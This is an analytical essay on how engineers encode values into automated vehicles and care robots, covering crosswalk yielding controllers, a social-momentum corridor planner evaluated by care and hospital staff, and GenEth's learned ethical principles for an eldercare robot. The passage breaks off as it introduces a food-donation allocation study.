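The oracle yielded when a pedestrian was behind the parked vehicle. The baseline slowed to get around the vehicle, then sped back up and narrowly missed the pedestrian. Thornton thought that tuning the baseline would probably fit it only to this scene.

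The planner, by contrast, slowed the car to about 2 metres per second and crept up behind the parked vehicle until there was no room left to steer round it. The steering program's look-ahead distance shrinks as the car slows, so at that speed it couldn't find a way past. Thornton ended the simulation after 12 seconds and judged the car too conservative. When she put the pedestrian in plain view, the baseline stopped correctly. The planner also stopped at the crosswalk, but it barely got round the parked vehicle first.

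The car was excessively cautious, even though its reward for finishing the path was twice the penalty for failing to yield, which on its face suggests rather pushy driving. The caution came at least partly from outside the reward numbers, including from the way the speed planner and the steering program worked together. Thornton first proposed improving the observation model, in which a detection was only modestly more likely when somebody was there than when nobody was.

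The solution method may also have contributed, because it assumes that the car will know the full state one step later. Thornton considered this assumption suitable because the car's actions don't gather information. But a human driver behind a parked lorry does gather information by edging forward, and a planner that makes this assumption assigns no value to doing so. Someone checking which values this car served would have to watch it drive as well as read its reward weights.

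### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

A penalty of 50 lets the car weigh failing to yield against its other goals, whereas many people would call yielding a duty. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) had already shown how to express both ideas in the mathematics of control.

Engineers often steer a car by minimising a cost function, which is a reward function turned upside down. Gerdes and Thornton give this one:

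J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e is the car's distance from its intended path at each time step, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. A larger C₁ keeps the car close to the path even if it has to steer sharply, while a larger C₂ gives gentler steering and a looser path. Weighing outcomes in this way matches consequentialism, the family of ethical theories that judge an act by its results. A constraint instead rules out some options entirely. A car with a constraint against collisions will avoid one whenever some combination of steering and braking makes that possible, however uncomfortable it is for the passengers. This matches deontology, which judges an act by duties and rules.

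An engineer could try to imitate a duty to avoid collisions by penalizing a collision a million times as heavily as a sharp turn. Gerdes and Thornton advise against this because such unequal penalties can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. They also think it hides the fact that one goal takes priority over the other.

They also would not have the car calculate injuries, because it would need information that its sensors can't supply and the results could be perverse. In an example they take from the researcher Noah Goodall, a car that minimises injury hits a motorcyclist who is wearing a helmet rather than one who isn't, which penalises people for wearing helmets. Their own constraints cover only collisions. The car should avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then other objects.

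Constraints can conflict, leaving the car with no permitted action. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which the car must satisfy unless the problem has no solution. The constraint then becomes a very large penalty, and the car compares its options by their penalties.

Gerdes and Thornton would treat traffic laws as costs rather than constraints. In one of their simulations, an obstacle blocks the lane. If the car may never cross a lane boundary, it stops behind the obstacle and stays there, lengthening the blockage for the drivers behind it. If crossing is penalized but allowed, the car can pass on the left where passing is legal and nothing is coming, or use the shoulder where the view is poor. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, likewise find that rigid rules work poorly in routine situations where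 legality and comfort conflict, such as an empty intersection.

Part of the case for costs is that drivers roll through stop signs, slightly exceed the speed limit, and get annoyed with anyone who doesn't. Gerdes has continued to argue along these lines, and Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports the view that the existing social contract around driving should apply to automated vehicles. Manders-Huits's objection applies here too, since drivers' habits don't show what a car ought to do. They are also the habits of one group. People who live beside a fast road might not accept that any contract they agreed to allows driving a few miles per hour over the limit.

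The argument for using penalties rather than constraints is stronger at the crosswalk, because the car doesn't know whether its duty applies. Its estimate of the probability p that someone is crossing almost never reaches zero, so a car that may not proceed while anyone might be crossing would almost never proceed. Designers could instead base the constraint on p, for example by forbidding the car to enter the crosswalk while p is above 1%. This makes the rule workable, but somebody still has to choose the threshold.

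### Who corrected the design

Thornton's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, presents two iterations of the crosswalk controller, more than most projects in the reviews report. Thornton tested the controllers in real time on an experimental car on a closed course. To help set the relative weights of following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law, she drew on virtue ethics, which bases right action on what a person of good character would do.

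*A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2019) describes a fuller version of her model than the early simulation, though it doesn't link this version to either iteration. The model's state includes the pedestrian's posture (distracted, walking or stopped) and the car's previous acceleration. The reward has separate terms for legality, safety, efficiency and smoothness. Smoothness benefits passengers, while including posture benefits pedestrians because the car can take account of someone looking at a phone.

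These changes are sensible, but they look like an engineer's corrections. A car that got stuck in the early simulation prompted the call for a better model. The thesis summary mentions tests of the car but no consultation with pedestrians or passengers between iterations. Tests on a closed course can show whether the car stops in time, but not whether someone on the kerb understands that it will stop or feels safe stepping out. The controller does not learn any of this while it is running, either. It updates its belief about where people are several times during an approach, but the weights stay as the engineers set them.

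Kapania and colleagues, who include Gerdes, proposed a simpler alternative with four modes: drive, yield, brake hard and speed up. They extended Thornton's specifications into testable requirements, such as avoiding a collision whenever a pedestrian chooses to cross, and normally braking at no more than 2 metres per second squared. One requirement deals with norms that vary by place. Nine US states and the District of Columbia require drivers to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk without signals, and another nineteen only require them to yield. The controller therefore has an adjustable boundary for the part of the crosswalk that counts as occupied, which is the whole crosswalk in California but only the car's half in Louisiana.

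The encoding is neat, but it covers only norms that legislators have written down. The design also assumes that the car can see where the pedestrian is, so it doesn't solve the problem of the parked vehicle blocking the view. The team tested the controller in simulation and on a real car with a virtual pedestrian.

Thornton and Gerdes took a crosswalk problem to a wider group. *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (Millar, Paz and colleagues, 2020) reports a four-hour workshop with 16 people from the automated vehicle industry, most of them engineers. The problem was to decide what a car should do when it is 100 feet from a crosswalk on a road with a 25 mph limit and a pedestrian at the edge has a 20% chance of stepping out.

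In the simplified example above, continuing would carry a penalty of 50 × 0.20 = 10, so the car should stop unless the penalty for delay is greater than 10. The participants received the California law, stopping distances and injury curves, none of which determines how large the delay penalty should be. Waiting to see what the pedestrian does also leaves the car less room to stop. At 25 mph, a car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs about 31 metres to stop, slightly more than 100 feet.

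The participants first discussed solutions without guidance. They then listed direct and indirect stakeholders, chose three to five of them, and wrote down their goals and values. Next they looked for tensions and tried to resolve one by removing it (for example, with a footbridge), by compromising, or by giving up one value for the other. Their lists of stakeholders were much longer than those some groups had made at the start. But they found it hard to think of values for each stakeholder, and saw no logical way to decide whose values to consider first.

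The workshop participants were imagining these values on other people's behalf, and one of them pointed out the weakness in that. If you asked people, the participant said, "they might surprise you", and they might then act differently from what they told you. Millar and colleagues judged the workshop a success based on what participants said about it. They didn't test whether it led to a better way of approaching a crosswalk, or whether pedestrians would have agreed with the lists.

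### Settling priorities during development

One proposal involves affected people earlier and makes the order of values an explicit part of the specification. Engineers already define an automated vehicle's operational design domain: the conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which it can operate safely. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) adds a value-aligned operational design domain. It specifies which values take priority in each context and when the vehicle should pass a decision to someone else. The aim is to settle as many priorities as possible during development, so that the vehicle doesn't have to solve moral dilemmas on the road.

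Safety might always rank above comfort, while other priorities depend on the trip. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a trip to an important meeting, when arriving on time outranks saving energy. The reverse may hold on a leisure trip. When neither priority clearly comes first, the car can leave the choice to the passenger or the fleet operator.

To find the priorities, Rakow and colleagues would have developers search for conflicts in a model before asking anyone about them. Their example is a cyclist who feels intimidated by cars that pass too close:

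1. The developers make rough, cautious assumptions about what each party values.
2. They model the encounter, including what the car and the cyclist each want, believe and can do. At first the model car gives little weight to the cyclist's comfort, so that problems show up.
3. A simulation or a systematic search finds situations in which a perfectly legal pass would still cause discomfort.
4. Cyclists watch these scenes, with different lighting and road surfaces, and respond. They may bring up things the developers hadn't considered, such as noise or splashing water.
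5. The developers revise the model and repeat the search until it reflects what people expect.

The fourth step adds what the Stanford crosswalk work seems to have lacked. It also fits a finding from the focus groups on home robots, that people give more useful criticism when they have something concrete to react to. So far it is a proposal, with no results from a vehicle or from real cyclists.

The handover rules seem less convincing. A passenger can reasonably choose between punctuality and energy, but when the passenger decides how closely to pass a cyclist, the cyclist bears all the discomfort. There is also no time to ask anyone when a dog runs into the road, as in AIhub's opening example.

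Rakow and colleagues also leave open how often a vehicle may set a social or moral goal aside before it counts as misaligned. One approach they suggest is a quota, such as putting environmental concerns ahead of driving efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. A tester could easily check this, but an average would be a poor measure for yielding at a crosswalk, since a car could yield to nine pedestrians out of ten and still hit the tenth. Because developers can't foresee every conflict, Rakow and colleagues would also monitor vehicles in use for signs of misalignment and revise the priorities based on what they find.

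## One robot, two sets of norms: hospital and care-home corridors

Nobody has written down how a delivery robot should pass a resident with a walking frame, and staff in one building may expect something different from staff in the next. Crosswalk rules also differ between California and Louisiana, but an engineer can look those up. Landuyt, an engineering student in Delft, worked on the problem of unwritten corridor norms during an internship at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a Dutch robotics firm of 10 to 20 people with a background in nuclear technology and remote control.

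The robot was PAL Robotics' Tiago, which has wheels and arms. It would carry goods and waste between wards. Since it would share the corridor with patients but never touch them, Landuyt looked for care values in how it moved. He drew those values from interviews, wrote them into the robot's code and then asked people to judge the result.

### The step that the care-centred method leaves out

Landuyt started from van Wynsberghe's care-centred method, whose six steps compare a care practice before and after a robot is introduced. Step 3 describes the robot, and step 4 analyses the practice with the robot in it. Somebody has to build or adapt the robot between these steps, but the method doesn't cover how to do this. One of the firm's engineers said that this "is where you get stuck".

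Engineers also rarely write a robot's software from scratch. The firm assembled its software from open-source packages, including Nav2, a standard navigation package designed mainly to get a robot to its destination efficiently. Unless someone decides otherwise, the robot will prioritise efficiency.

Landuyt's interviews with four engineers suggested that they cared about ethics, contrary to his initial idea that engineers might not care enough. They wanted the robot to meet patients' needs, but while they could measure how many kilograms it lifted, they had no measure of how a patient experienced it. "Because you cannot measure it, it is difficult to take into account", one explained. The project lead admitted that the firm left this kind of evaluation until the last moment because it had no structure for doing it earlier. Landuyt concluded that the engineers had the moral will but lacked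 the "moral skill", by which he means the tools for turning a value into a specification.

To address this, he adds a development phase in which engineers check the software they inherit for built-in priorities, test the robot in a simulation where it can detect people, and record each departure from the requirements and the reason for it. The evaluation then feeds into another round. This phase seems useful because van Wynsberghe's last step can recommend a redesign but leaves the engineers to work out how to do it.

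The evidence that the method helps engineers is informal. The engineers were mostly silent when Landuyt presented the ethical requirements as text, but began to argue about them after he redrew the method as a cycle. He worked among them every day and acknowledges that these relationships probably influenced their response.

### Nurses and engineers using the same words

To learn what care staff valued, Landuyt sat in on interviews that a partner project was already holding at a care facility, and put some questions of his own to nurses and therapists. Together with the engineers, 19 people took part. He found that the two groups used the same words for different things:

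| Word | Care staff | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Reading a person's body language | Detecting an obstacle or event |
| Responsibility | Taking work off the staff | Being accountable when the robot fails |
| Competence | Patients trust the robot | The robot completes its task |
| Responsiveness | The patient feels heard | The robot gives a signal, such as a light |
| Reciprocity | Contact, such as a chat over coffee | A pleasant extra |
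| Justice | Not excluding older people | A general solution for everyone |

An engineer described attentiveness as a trigger, where a sensor detects that a patient has left the bed and the robot sends an alarm. A member of the care staff wanted real contact and the feeling that the robot "goes with you". Both could have signed a document calling for an attentive robot while expecting different machines.

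The table probably exaggerates the gap. It is based on four engineers from one firm, and some of their remarks are weak evidence. One remark used to show that engineers reduce attentiveness to obstacle detection was that environmental awareness would be important, and a nurse might well have said the same. The engineers may also have been describing what a robot can do, while the care staff described what good care is. Still, correcting the misunderstanding after the robot was finished would be expensive.

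### How responsiveness became a way of moving

Landuyt used a value hierarchy to get from these words to something an engineer could build. For responsiveness, the chain runs as follows:

- Value: responsiveness, meaning that patients feel the caregiver has reacted to their need.
- Norm: move in a way that lets people tell what the robot is about to do.
- Requirement: the planner must express the robot's intention in its path, for example by turning before it drives off.

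Robotics researchers call motion of this kind legible. The step from value to norm is questionable, though, because a robot can signal what it will do without reacting to anyone. A bus with its indicator on is legible to a passenger running after it, even if it leaves without them. The requirement is also hard to test, since it doesn't specify how many people must guess the robot's intention, or how soon.

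Landuyt filled part of the gap with two more chains. The first led from attentiveness to a planner that gives people more weight than objects. The second led from justice to settings that could differ between sites, because he did not want one standard to suit some sites at the expense of others.

Together these requirements ruled out the standard Nav2 planner, which tends to stop or rotate on the spot when a person blocks its way. Landuyt replaced it with social momentum, a method from the robotics researcher Christoforos Mavrogiannis and colleagues in which the robot makes clear early on which side it will pass. The Tiago's wheels let it slide sideways without turning, which is efficient but gives people no warning, so Landuyt's controller makes it turn first. The controller also limits the robot to 0.4 metres per second, less than a third of normal walking speed.

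Tests with people walking past a real robot give some evidence that this way of moving helps. For *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) used room dividers to build a two-metre-wide hallway in their laboratory, and had 45 people walk up and down it while a robot came towards them. The robot used five different planners with each person. On a nine-point scale of competence, social momentum scored 5.75 and a planner with no legibility term scored 5.05. People also changed speed less abruptly when the robot used social momentum.

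But participants did not find it significantly easier to tell where the robot was going. A planner that signalled a randomly chosen side, and kept to it whatever the person did, also scored 5.05. One participant complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style". People seem to have liked the robot's adjustment to them more than the clarity of its signal, and that adjustment is closer to what the nurses meant by responsiveness. The participants came from a university and were 22 years old on average, so people in a care home might respond differently.

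### How the planner scores a path

Every 0.05 seconds, Landuyt's controller generates 250 candidate paths, each covering the next three seconds. It gives every path a cost:

J = w_goal C_goal + w_safe C_obs + w_social C_momentum

As in the crosswalk car's cost function, each term has a weight, here written w. The goal term penalises lack of progress, the safety term penalises getting too close to people or objects, and the social term rewards keeping to one side. The controller steers towards the lowest-cost paths, then repeats the process 0.05 seconds later with new positions.

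The social term uses angular momentum, a quantity from physics that describes how two bodies move around each other. If a robot and a person are moving towards each other along parallel lines, their angular momentum equals half the gap between the lines multiplied by their combined speed. Its sign shows which side they will pass on.

1. The robot drives at 0.4 metres per second and a person walks towards it at 1 metre per second, along a line half a metre to the robot's left. The momentum is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.35.
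2. If the robot crosses over so that the person is half a metre to its right, the momentum becomes −0.35. On the way it passes through zero, where the two are on course to collide.
3. The code compares each point on a candidate path with the next. If the sign stays the same, the code subtracts 11 times the size of the momentum. Here that lowers the cost by 3.85.
4. If the sign changes, the code adds 10 instead, which makes that step about 14 points worse than staying on the same side.

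The penalty discourages the robot from repeatedly switching sides, which would prolong a problem that also occurs between people. Two people meet in a corridor, both step to the same side, then both step to the other. If the robot commits to a side early, the other person can settle on a side too.

However, the formula doesn't favour left or right. A robot could pass everyone on the side that local people consider wrong and still earn the full reward, as long as it did so consistently. The formula therefore doesn't account for the preference of the Swiss nursing-home residents who wanted to be overtaken on the left. Landuyt recommends that future planners include such local traffic rules. In *Improving the autonomous navigation of a care robot by following social norms*, Nambinayakanahalli Hanumantha (2023) at the University of Twente had already proposed a system to make ROSE, another care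 robot from the same firm, keep to the right and respect personal space.

The social term also depends on speed, which gives the robot a stronger incentive to move over for a nurse than for a patient, even though the nurse is better able to dodge it. Landuyt's simulated nurses walk at 1.43 metres per second or faster, and his patients at less than 0.7. With the robot moving at 0.4, the combined speed is 1.83 for a nurse walking at 1.43 and 0.9 for a patient walking at 0.5. Each extra centimetre of room therefore earns the robot about twice as much when it meets the nurse.

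### Does politeness count 5.5 times as much as progress?

Landuyt found that the weights in the social momentum code he had inherited were hard-coded, so changing them meant editing the source code. The reward for keeping to a consistent side had a weight of −11.0, and the goal term had a weight of 2.0. From the ratio of their sizes, he concluded that politeness counted 5.5 times as much as efficiency in the robot's decisions.

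That would be true only if the two terms were on the same scale. At the crosswalk, comparing weights made sense because each number was the price of a single event, such as failing to yield. Here each weight multiplies a quantity that has its own units and typical size. Suppose the goal term is the distance left at the end of a candidate path, in metres, and compare two paths past the person in the example:

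- The straight path brings the robot 1.2 metres closer to its goal and keeps the half-metre gap, for a momentum of 0.35.
- The wide path brings it only 1.1 metres closer, but increases the gap to 0.6 metres on average, for a momentum of about 0.42.

The wide path loses 0.1 metres of progress, which lowers its score by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. It gains 11 × 0.07 = 0.77 at each comparison between points on the path. A three-second path has 15 points and so 14 comparisons, for a total gain of about 10.8. The gain from politeness is therefore about 54 times the loss from slower progress. The robot would give up as much as 5.4 metres of progress for those 10 centimetres of room, although it can travel only 1.2 metres in three seconds.

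Suppose the programmer had instead measured the distance to the goal in centimetres. The weights are still 11 and 2, but the penalty for lost progress is now 2 × 10 = 20 points, so the robot takes the straight path. The ratio of the weights is 5.5 in both cases, so it doesn't measure how polite the robot is.

Goyal and colleagues used the same weight of 11 for social momentum in their hallway. They used 100 for their three other legible planners, because the term it multiplied was a probability, which can't exceed 1. The difference in weights therefore doesn't show which planner was more polite, and in practice social momentum made the widest and earliest swerves of all.

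They also tuned each planner separately to balance progress against avoiding collisions. This suggests that 11 was less arbitrary than Landuyt supposed, since somebody may have adjusted the planner until it drove well. But driving well in a laboratory is an engineer's standard, and nurses and residents had no say in the number. Landuyt's arithmetic was wrong, but his main complaint still holds. The choice of how far a robot should go out of its way for people was a constant in the code, where the people affected could not see it and the next engineer might easily overlook it.

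He proposes that teams list the cost functions in any software they inherit and check whether the weights are adjustable. He also suggests giving care staff a slider between urgency and comfort. Its labels would need to describe behaviour people can judge. A nurse can't know whether a weight of 11 is too high, but can probably say whether a robot should go half a metre out of its way to give a patient more room. Residents would also need a say in the slider's setting, because staff have more to gain from a robot that hurries.

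### The two planners in a simulated corridor

Landuyt compared the planners in a simulated hospital corridor. At first the simulated people appeared on the screen but the robot's laser scanner could not detect them, so he wrote a program that took their positions from the simulator and passed them to the planner. This solved the problem, but it also gave social momentum better information than a real robot would get from its sensors, much like the crosswalk controller that always had the pedestrian's position.

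Landuyt's measures included the time each planner took to reach its goal, jerk, path irregularity and how close the robot came to people. Jerk is how quickly the robot's acceleration changes, and he took 5 metres per second cubed as the limit for comfortable motion. Path irregularity is the distance the robot drives divided by the straight-line distance.

| Measure | Standard planner | Social momentum |
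|---|---|---|
| Typical jerk, busy hallway and narrow pass | 12–14 m/s³ | 3–4 m/s³ |
| Path irregularity, narrow pass | About 1.2 | About 1.5 |
| Distance to people | Generally larger in the busy hallway | Often less than 0.45 m |

Social momentum was much smoother, but it took longer routes. To cover a straight-line distance of 20 metres, it would drive about 30 metres, while the standard planner would drive 24. It also sometimes froze in narrow hallways because it wrongly predicted an imminent collision.

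The most awkward result is that the planner Landuyt had chosen for its attentiveness often came within 0.45 metres of people, which he counted as an intrusion into what the anthropologist Edward Hall called the intimate zone. This is less surprising given the formula, whose social term rewards a larger gap, multiplied by speed, so the robot can earn some reward even when it passes a fast walker at arm's length or less.

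The simulation can't show how often this would happen with real people, because Landuyt's simulated people followed fixed routes and kept walking even when they were about to hit the robot. Real nurses would step aside, but some care-home residents could not, so the simulation may be more realistic for them.

The comparison was also uneven, as Landuyt points out. The standard planner had a map of the building, while social momentum used only information about its immediate surroundings and had trouble with walls. Part of its extra distance therefore came from lacking a map. People who found its movements erratic may have been reacting to this limitation rather than to how it behaved around them.

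### What the votes show

Landuyt then showed videos of both planners to 20 people: seven care workers, four support staff, three managers, three robotics engineers, one doctor, and two people he lists as user or support representatives. They watched three scenes: a busy hallway, a narrow pass with a wheelchair user, and an emergency in which a nurse rushes towards the robot while someone approaches from behind. He asked them how their bodies would react to each robot and what attitude the robot would have if it were a colleague. For each scene, they chose the planner they would want installed permanently.

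Landuyt reports that in the first two scenes, hospital stakeholders chose the standard planner because it was predictable and kept to its lane, while care-home stakeholders preferred social momentum. They saw its detours as attentive and the standard planner's stopping and waiting as a lack of reciprocity. In the emergency, nearly everyone chose social momentum because it moved out of the way.

His appendix gives the individual choices, though for only 16 of the 20 people. Counting them gives a different picture:

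| Votes for social momentum | Busy hallway | Narrow pass | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home (7 people) | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Hospital (6 people) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Clinic or disability care (3 people) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All (16 people) | 4 | 2 | 14 |

In both ordinary scenes, most voters at the care home and at the hospital chose the standard planner. Social momentum had somewhat more support at the care home in the busy hallway, with three votes out of seven compared with one out of six at the hospital. But if the site made no difference, chance would give the care home at least three of those four votes about one time in three.

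The missing votes could change the result for the busy hallway but not for the narrow pass. Even if all four people worked in care homes and chose social momentum, care-home workers would still prefer the standard planner in the narrow pass by six votes to five.

The groups also differed in more than workplace, since two of the six hospital voters were robotics engineers. Only one voter was a patient, who lived in the care home and chose the standard planner for the busy hallway and social momentum for the other two scenes. Landuyt describes how care-home residents experienced the robot's yielding, but these votes can't support a claim about residents in general. Watching a video also doesn't convey how it feels to have a robot pass 40 centimetres away.

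Even so, Landuyt's interviews suggest that people at the two sites had different reasons for their choices, and these reasons could matter in a redesign. For instance, a roboticist told him that quietness matters in hospitals but is often unimportant in care homes because many residents are hard of hearing. This claim would be worth checking with residents who hear well.

The votes differ far more between situations than between sites. Social momentum won 2 votes out of 16 in the narrow pass and 14 out of 16 in the emergency. Based on these votes, a designer who could make the robot recognise only one thing would do better to choose an approaching emergency than the type of building.

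In the emergency, people chose the planner that kept traffic flowing, although in the earlier interviews they had talked mostly about justice and patients' autonomy. Landuyt takes this as a sign that people endorse values in interviews but drop them when faced with a prototype. However, people choosing between videos are also only saying what they would want. They can consistently want a robot to respect patients' independence and also to get out of the way of a running nurse.

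### Two sets of settings that conflict with the evidence

From the evaluation, Landuyt drew up one set of guidelines for each site:

| | Hospital | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| Main value | Competence | Attentiveness |
| Speed | Steady, above 0.8 m/s on average | Slows down near people, to a stop if necessary |
| Safety margin | Narrow | Wide |
| When paths conflict | Keeps its line and expects the person to adapt | Moves aside or stops |

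Adjusting a robot to its site is sensible, and these guidelines are specific enough for others to criticise, but they have many faults. For example, Landuyt later reverses the safety margins, giving the hospital the wide one and the care home the narrow one. An engineer who followed that passage would have the robot pass closest to care-home residents, who are least able to step aside.

The hospital speed is also twice the 0.4 metres per second that his own code allows. He set that limit to keep interactions safe, so someone would have to decide whether 0.8 metres per second is safe before a hospital could use the guideline.

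The care-home settings fit poorly with the reasons people gave. Under the guideline, the robot should stop rather than manoeuvre around people, although care-home stakeholders had reportedly disliked the standard planner for stopping and waiting. The robot should also keep a wide margin, which social momentum often failed to do. Neither set has a rule for emergencies, the one scene on which nearly everybody agreed. A hospital robot that keeps its course and leaves the other person to adapt would be in the way of the rushing nurse.

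Who should yield may also depend on what the robot is carrying. Landuyt's interview guide for nurses included a question about whether the robot should always give way to people, or have priority when delivering urgent blood samples. With one setting for the whole hospital, the robot would have the same priority whether it was carrying those samples or dirty linen.

Landuyt calls this stage "closing the loop", and people's reactions did lead to proposals for the next version. But this is feedback through redesign, and the robot itself learned nothing from the votes. Landuyt also didn't build the two versions and take them back to the same people, which would have been a good way to catch the reversed margins. He measured preferences only once, so the study can't show whether either set of settings would still suit its site a year later, when staff had got used to the robot or found ways around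 it.

### Two wards in the same hospital

Stronger evidence that sites differ comes from a study of a robot that people worked with. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) examines how workflow and the social and physical environment affected people's responses to an autonomous delivery robot in a hospital. It uses ethnographic data, gathered by observing and talking to people at work.

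One hospital used a box-shaped robot called TUG, which found its own way through corridors and lifts and announced its deliveries. According to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, staff on the post-natal ward loved it, and one called it "my buddy", but people on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying.

The wards differed in how they worked. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, explains that the post-natal unit had fewer critical situations and its staff had fewer tasks to juggle. A maintenance worker who had no patients to transport was always there to load the linen. Boinot concludes that designers should fit a robot to the particular unit and its working culture rather than to the whole organisation.

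This supports Landuyt's view that one standard won't suit everyone, but it also suggests that his two sets of settings are too coarse, because a "hospital mode" would treat the post-natal and oncology wards alike. Even the best planner may be unable to fix some of the difference between the wards. If staff are too busy to deal with a delivery, the robot will annoy them even if it keeps a perfect distance from everyone in the corridor. The hospital might then do better to change who unloads it.

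## Learning a rule from people's judgments: an eldercare robot and a food-donation system

People who can't judge a weight in a formula can usually say which of two actions is better. Given enough of these judgments, a program can infer the rule behind them, so nobody has to set the weights by hand. Two research groups tried this in the 2010s. One collected judgments from ethicists for an eldercare robot, and the other collected them from the staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations of a charity that passes on surplus food.

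### From a refused pill to a rule

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns a rule from ethicists' verdicts. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, later used the program with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute to guide a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in eldercare.

Their approach is based on prima facie duties, such as preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, which are binding unless a more pressing duty overrides them. An ethicist working with the program scores two possible actions by how far each satisfies a duty (a positive number) or violates it (a negative one), then decides which action is right.

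In one case, a resident refuses medication and the robot has to decide whether to notify an overseer, such as a nurse. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the scores and the principle that GenEth learned:

1. Notifying scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy.
2. Not notifying scores −1 for preventing harm and +1 for respecting autonomy.
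3. The ethicist judges notifying to be right here. The program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one, which gives +2 for harm and −2 for autonomy.
4. From this and other cases, the program derives a principle with three alternative conditions. One action is preferable to another if it scores at least 1 point better on harm, or at least 3 points better on benefit. It is also preferable if it is at most 1 point worse on harm, 3 points worse on benefit and 1 point worse on autonomy.
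5. Notifying is 2 points better on harm, so it meets the first condition. Not notifying is 2 points worse on harm and meets none of them. The robot notifies the nurse.

If each action meets a condition against the other, they count as equally good and the robot may take either.

The same principle can favour the resident's choice. Suppose the medication only makes the resident a little more comfortable, so no harm is at stake. Notifying scores +1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, and not notifying scores the reverse. The 2-point advantage on benefit falls short of the required 3, so the robot does not notify. If the benefit scores were +2 and −2, it would.

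GenEth finds these conditions by starting with a principle that allows everything and tightening it. In one example, a car can take over from its driver. The driver steers round an object into a clear lane, and the ethicist decides that the car should not interfere, so GenEth raises the minimum score for autonomy until the principle no longer allows the car to take over. In the next case, the driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. The tightened principle would forbid this, so GenEth adds a second condition that allows staying in lane to justify overriding the driver.

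The program also detects contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to find a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. This is an advantage over fitting weights, which can average out a contradiction without anyone noticing. Anderson and Anderson had another reason for avoiding weights. They had proved in earlier work that a fixed weight for each duty can't capture how duties interact.

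### The robot's next action

On the Nao, the principle ranks everything the robot could do next. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show a moment at which it has six options and seven duties. Three of the duties score zero for every option, which leaves these:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good to patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
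| Charge battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind about medication | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot chooses to remind the patient. Adding up the scores would have produced a tie, because charging, reminding and looking for a task each total −1.

The scores come from what the robot perceives, such as a low battery, a refusal or a patient who has not moved for a long time. Somebody had to decide how many points each perception is worth. In the table, notifying the overseer takes away twice as many autonomy points as warning the patient. A resident who hates being reported to the nurses might think that penalty far too small, while another who often forgets pills might not mind being reported. The method therefore removes the hand-set weights but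 still relies on hand-set scores, which also involve value judgments.

The robot also adapts to residents only within a fixed principle. Anderson and Anderson imagine a robot called ETHEL that accepts a resident's first request to take his medication later. It reminds him again when a doctor says he will soon be in pain, and fetches a nurse if he ignores the reminder. His reactions change the scores and therefore ETHEL's actions, but they never change the principle. ETHEL would still fetch a nurse even if every resident in the building resented the visit.

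### Testing the principle on other ethicists

To check the principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140, or 88%. On each question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program.

This test was easier than it sounds, because about 60% of the questions came from cases that GenEth had learned from, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. That is still high, but it measures whether ethicists agree with one another, and no residents took the test.

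Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, expect agreement because they think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Residents and staff at the Swiss nursing home disagreed about whether a robot should persuade people who refuse therapy, which gives some reason to doubt this. The ethicists also agreed least on a similar question, whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Anderson and Anderson answer that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. This limit is sensible, but it would not apply to a question on which the ethicists agree and the residents don't.

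Manufacturers do not seem to have adopted the idea, since Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) found no evidence of ethical reasoning in commercial eldercare robots. Chen, Arkin and colleagues also use cases, but they don't rely on a single consensus. Their paper, *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, draws cases from several ethical frameworks because people disagree about which moral theory is correct.

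### Asking the people who move the food

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, to let the people involved in its service build the rule for allocating donations. Shops and canteens call the charity when they have food about to expire, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer delivers the food. On busy days each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

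The food-donation system involves a conflict between values much like the one at the crosswalk, though it has no robot. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time, but it also sends more food to places that need it less, because donors tend to be in wealthier areas.

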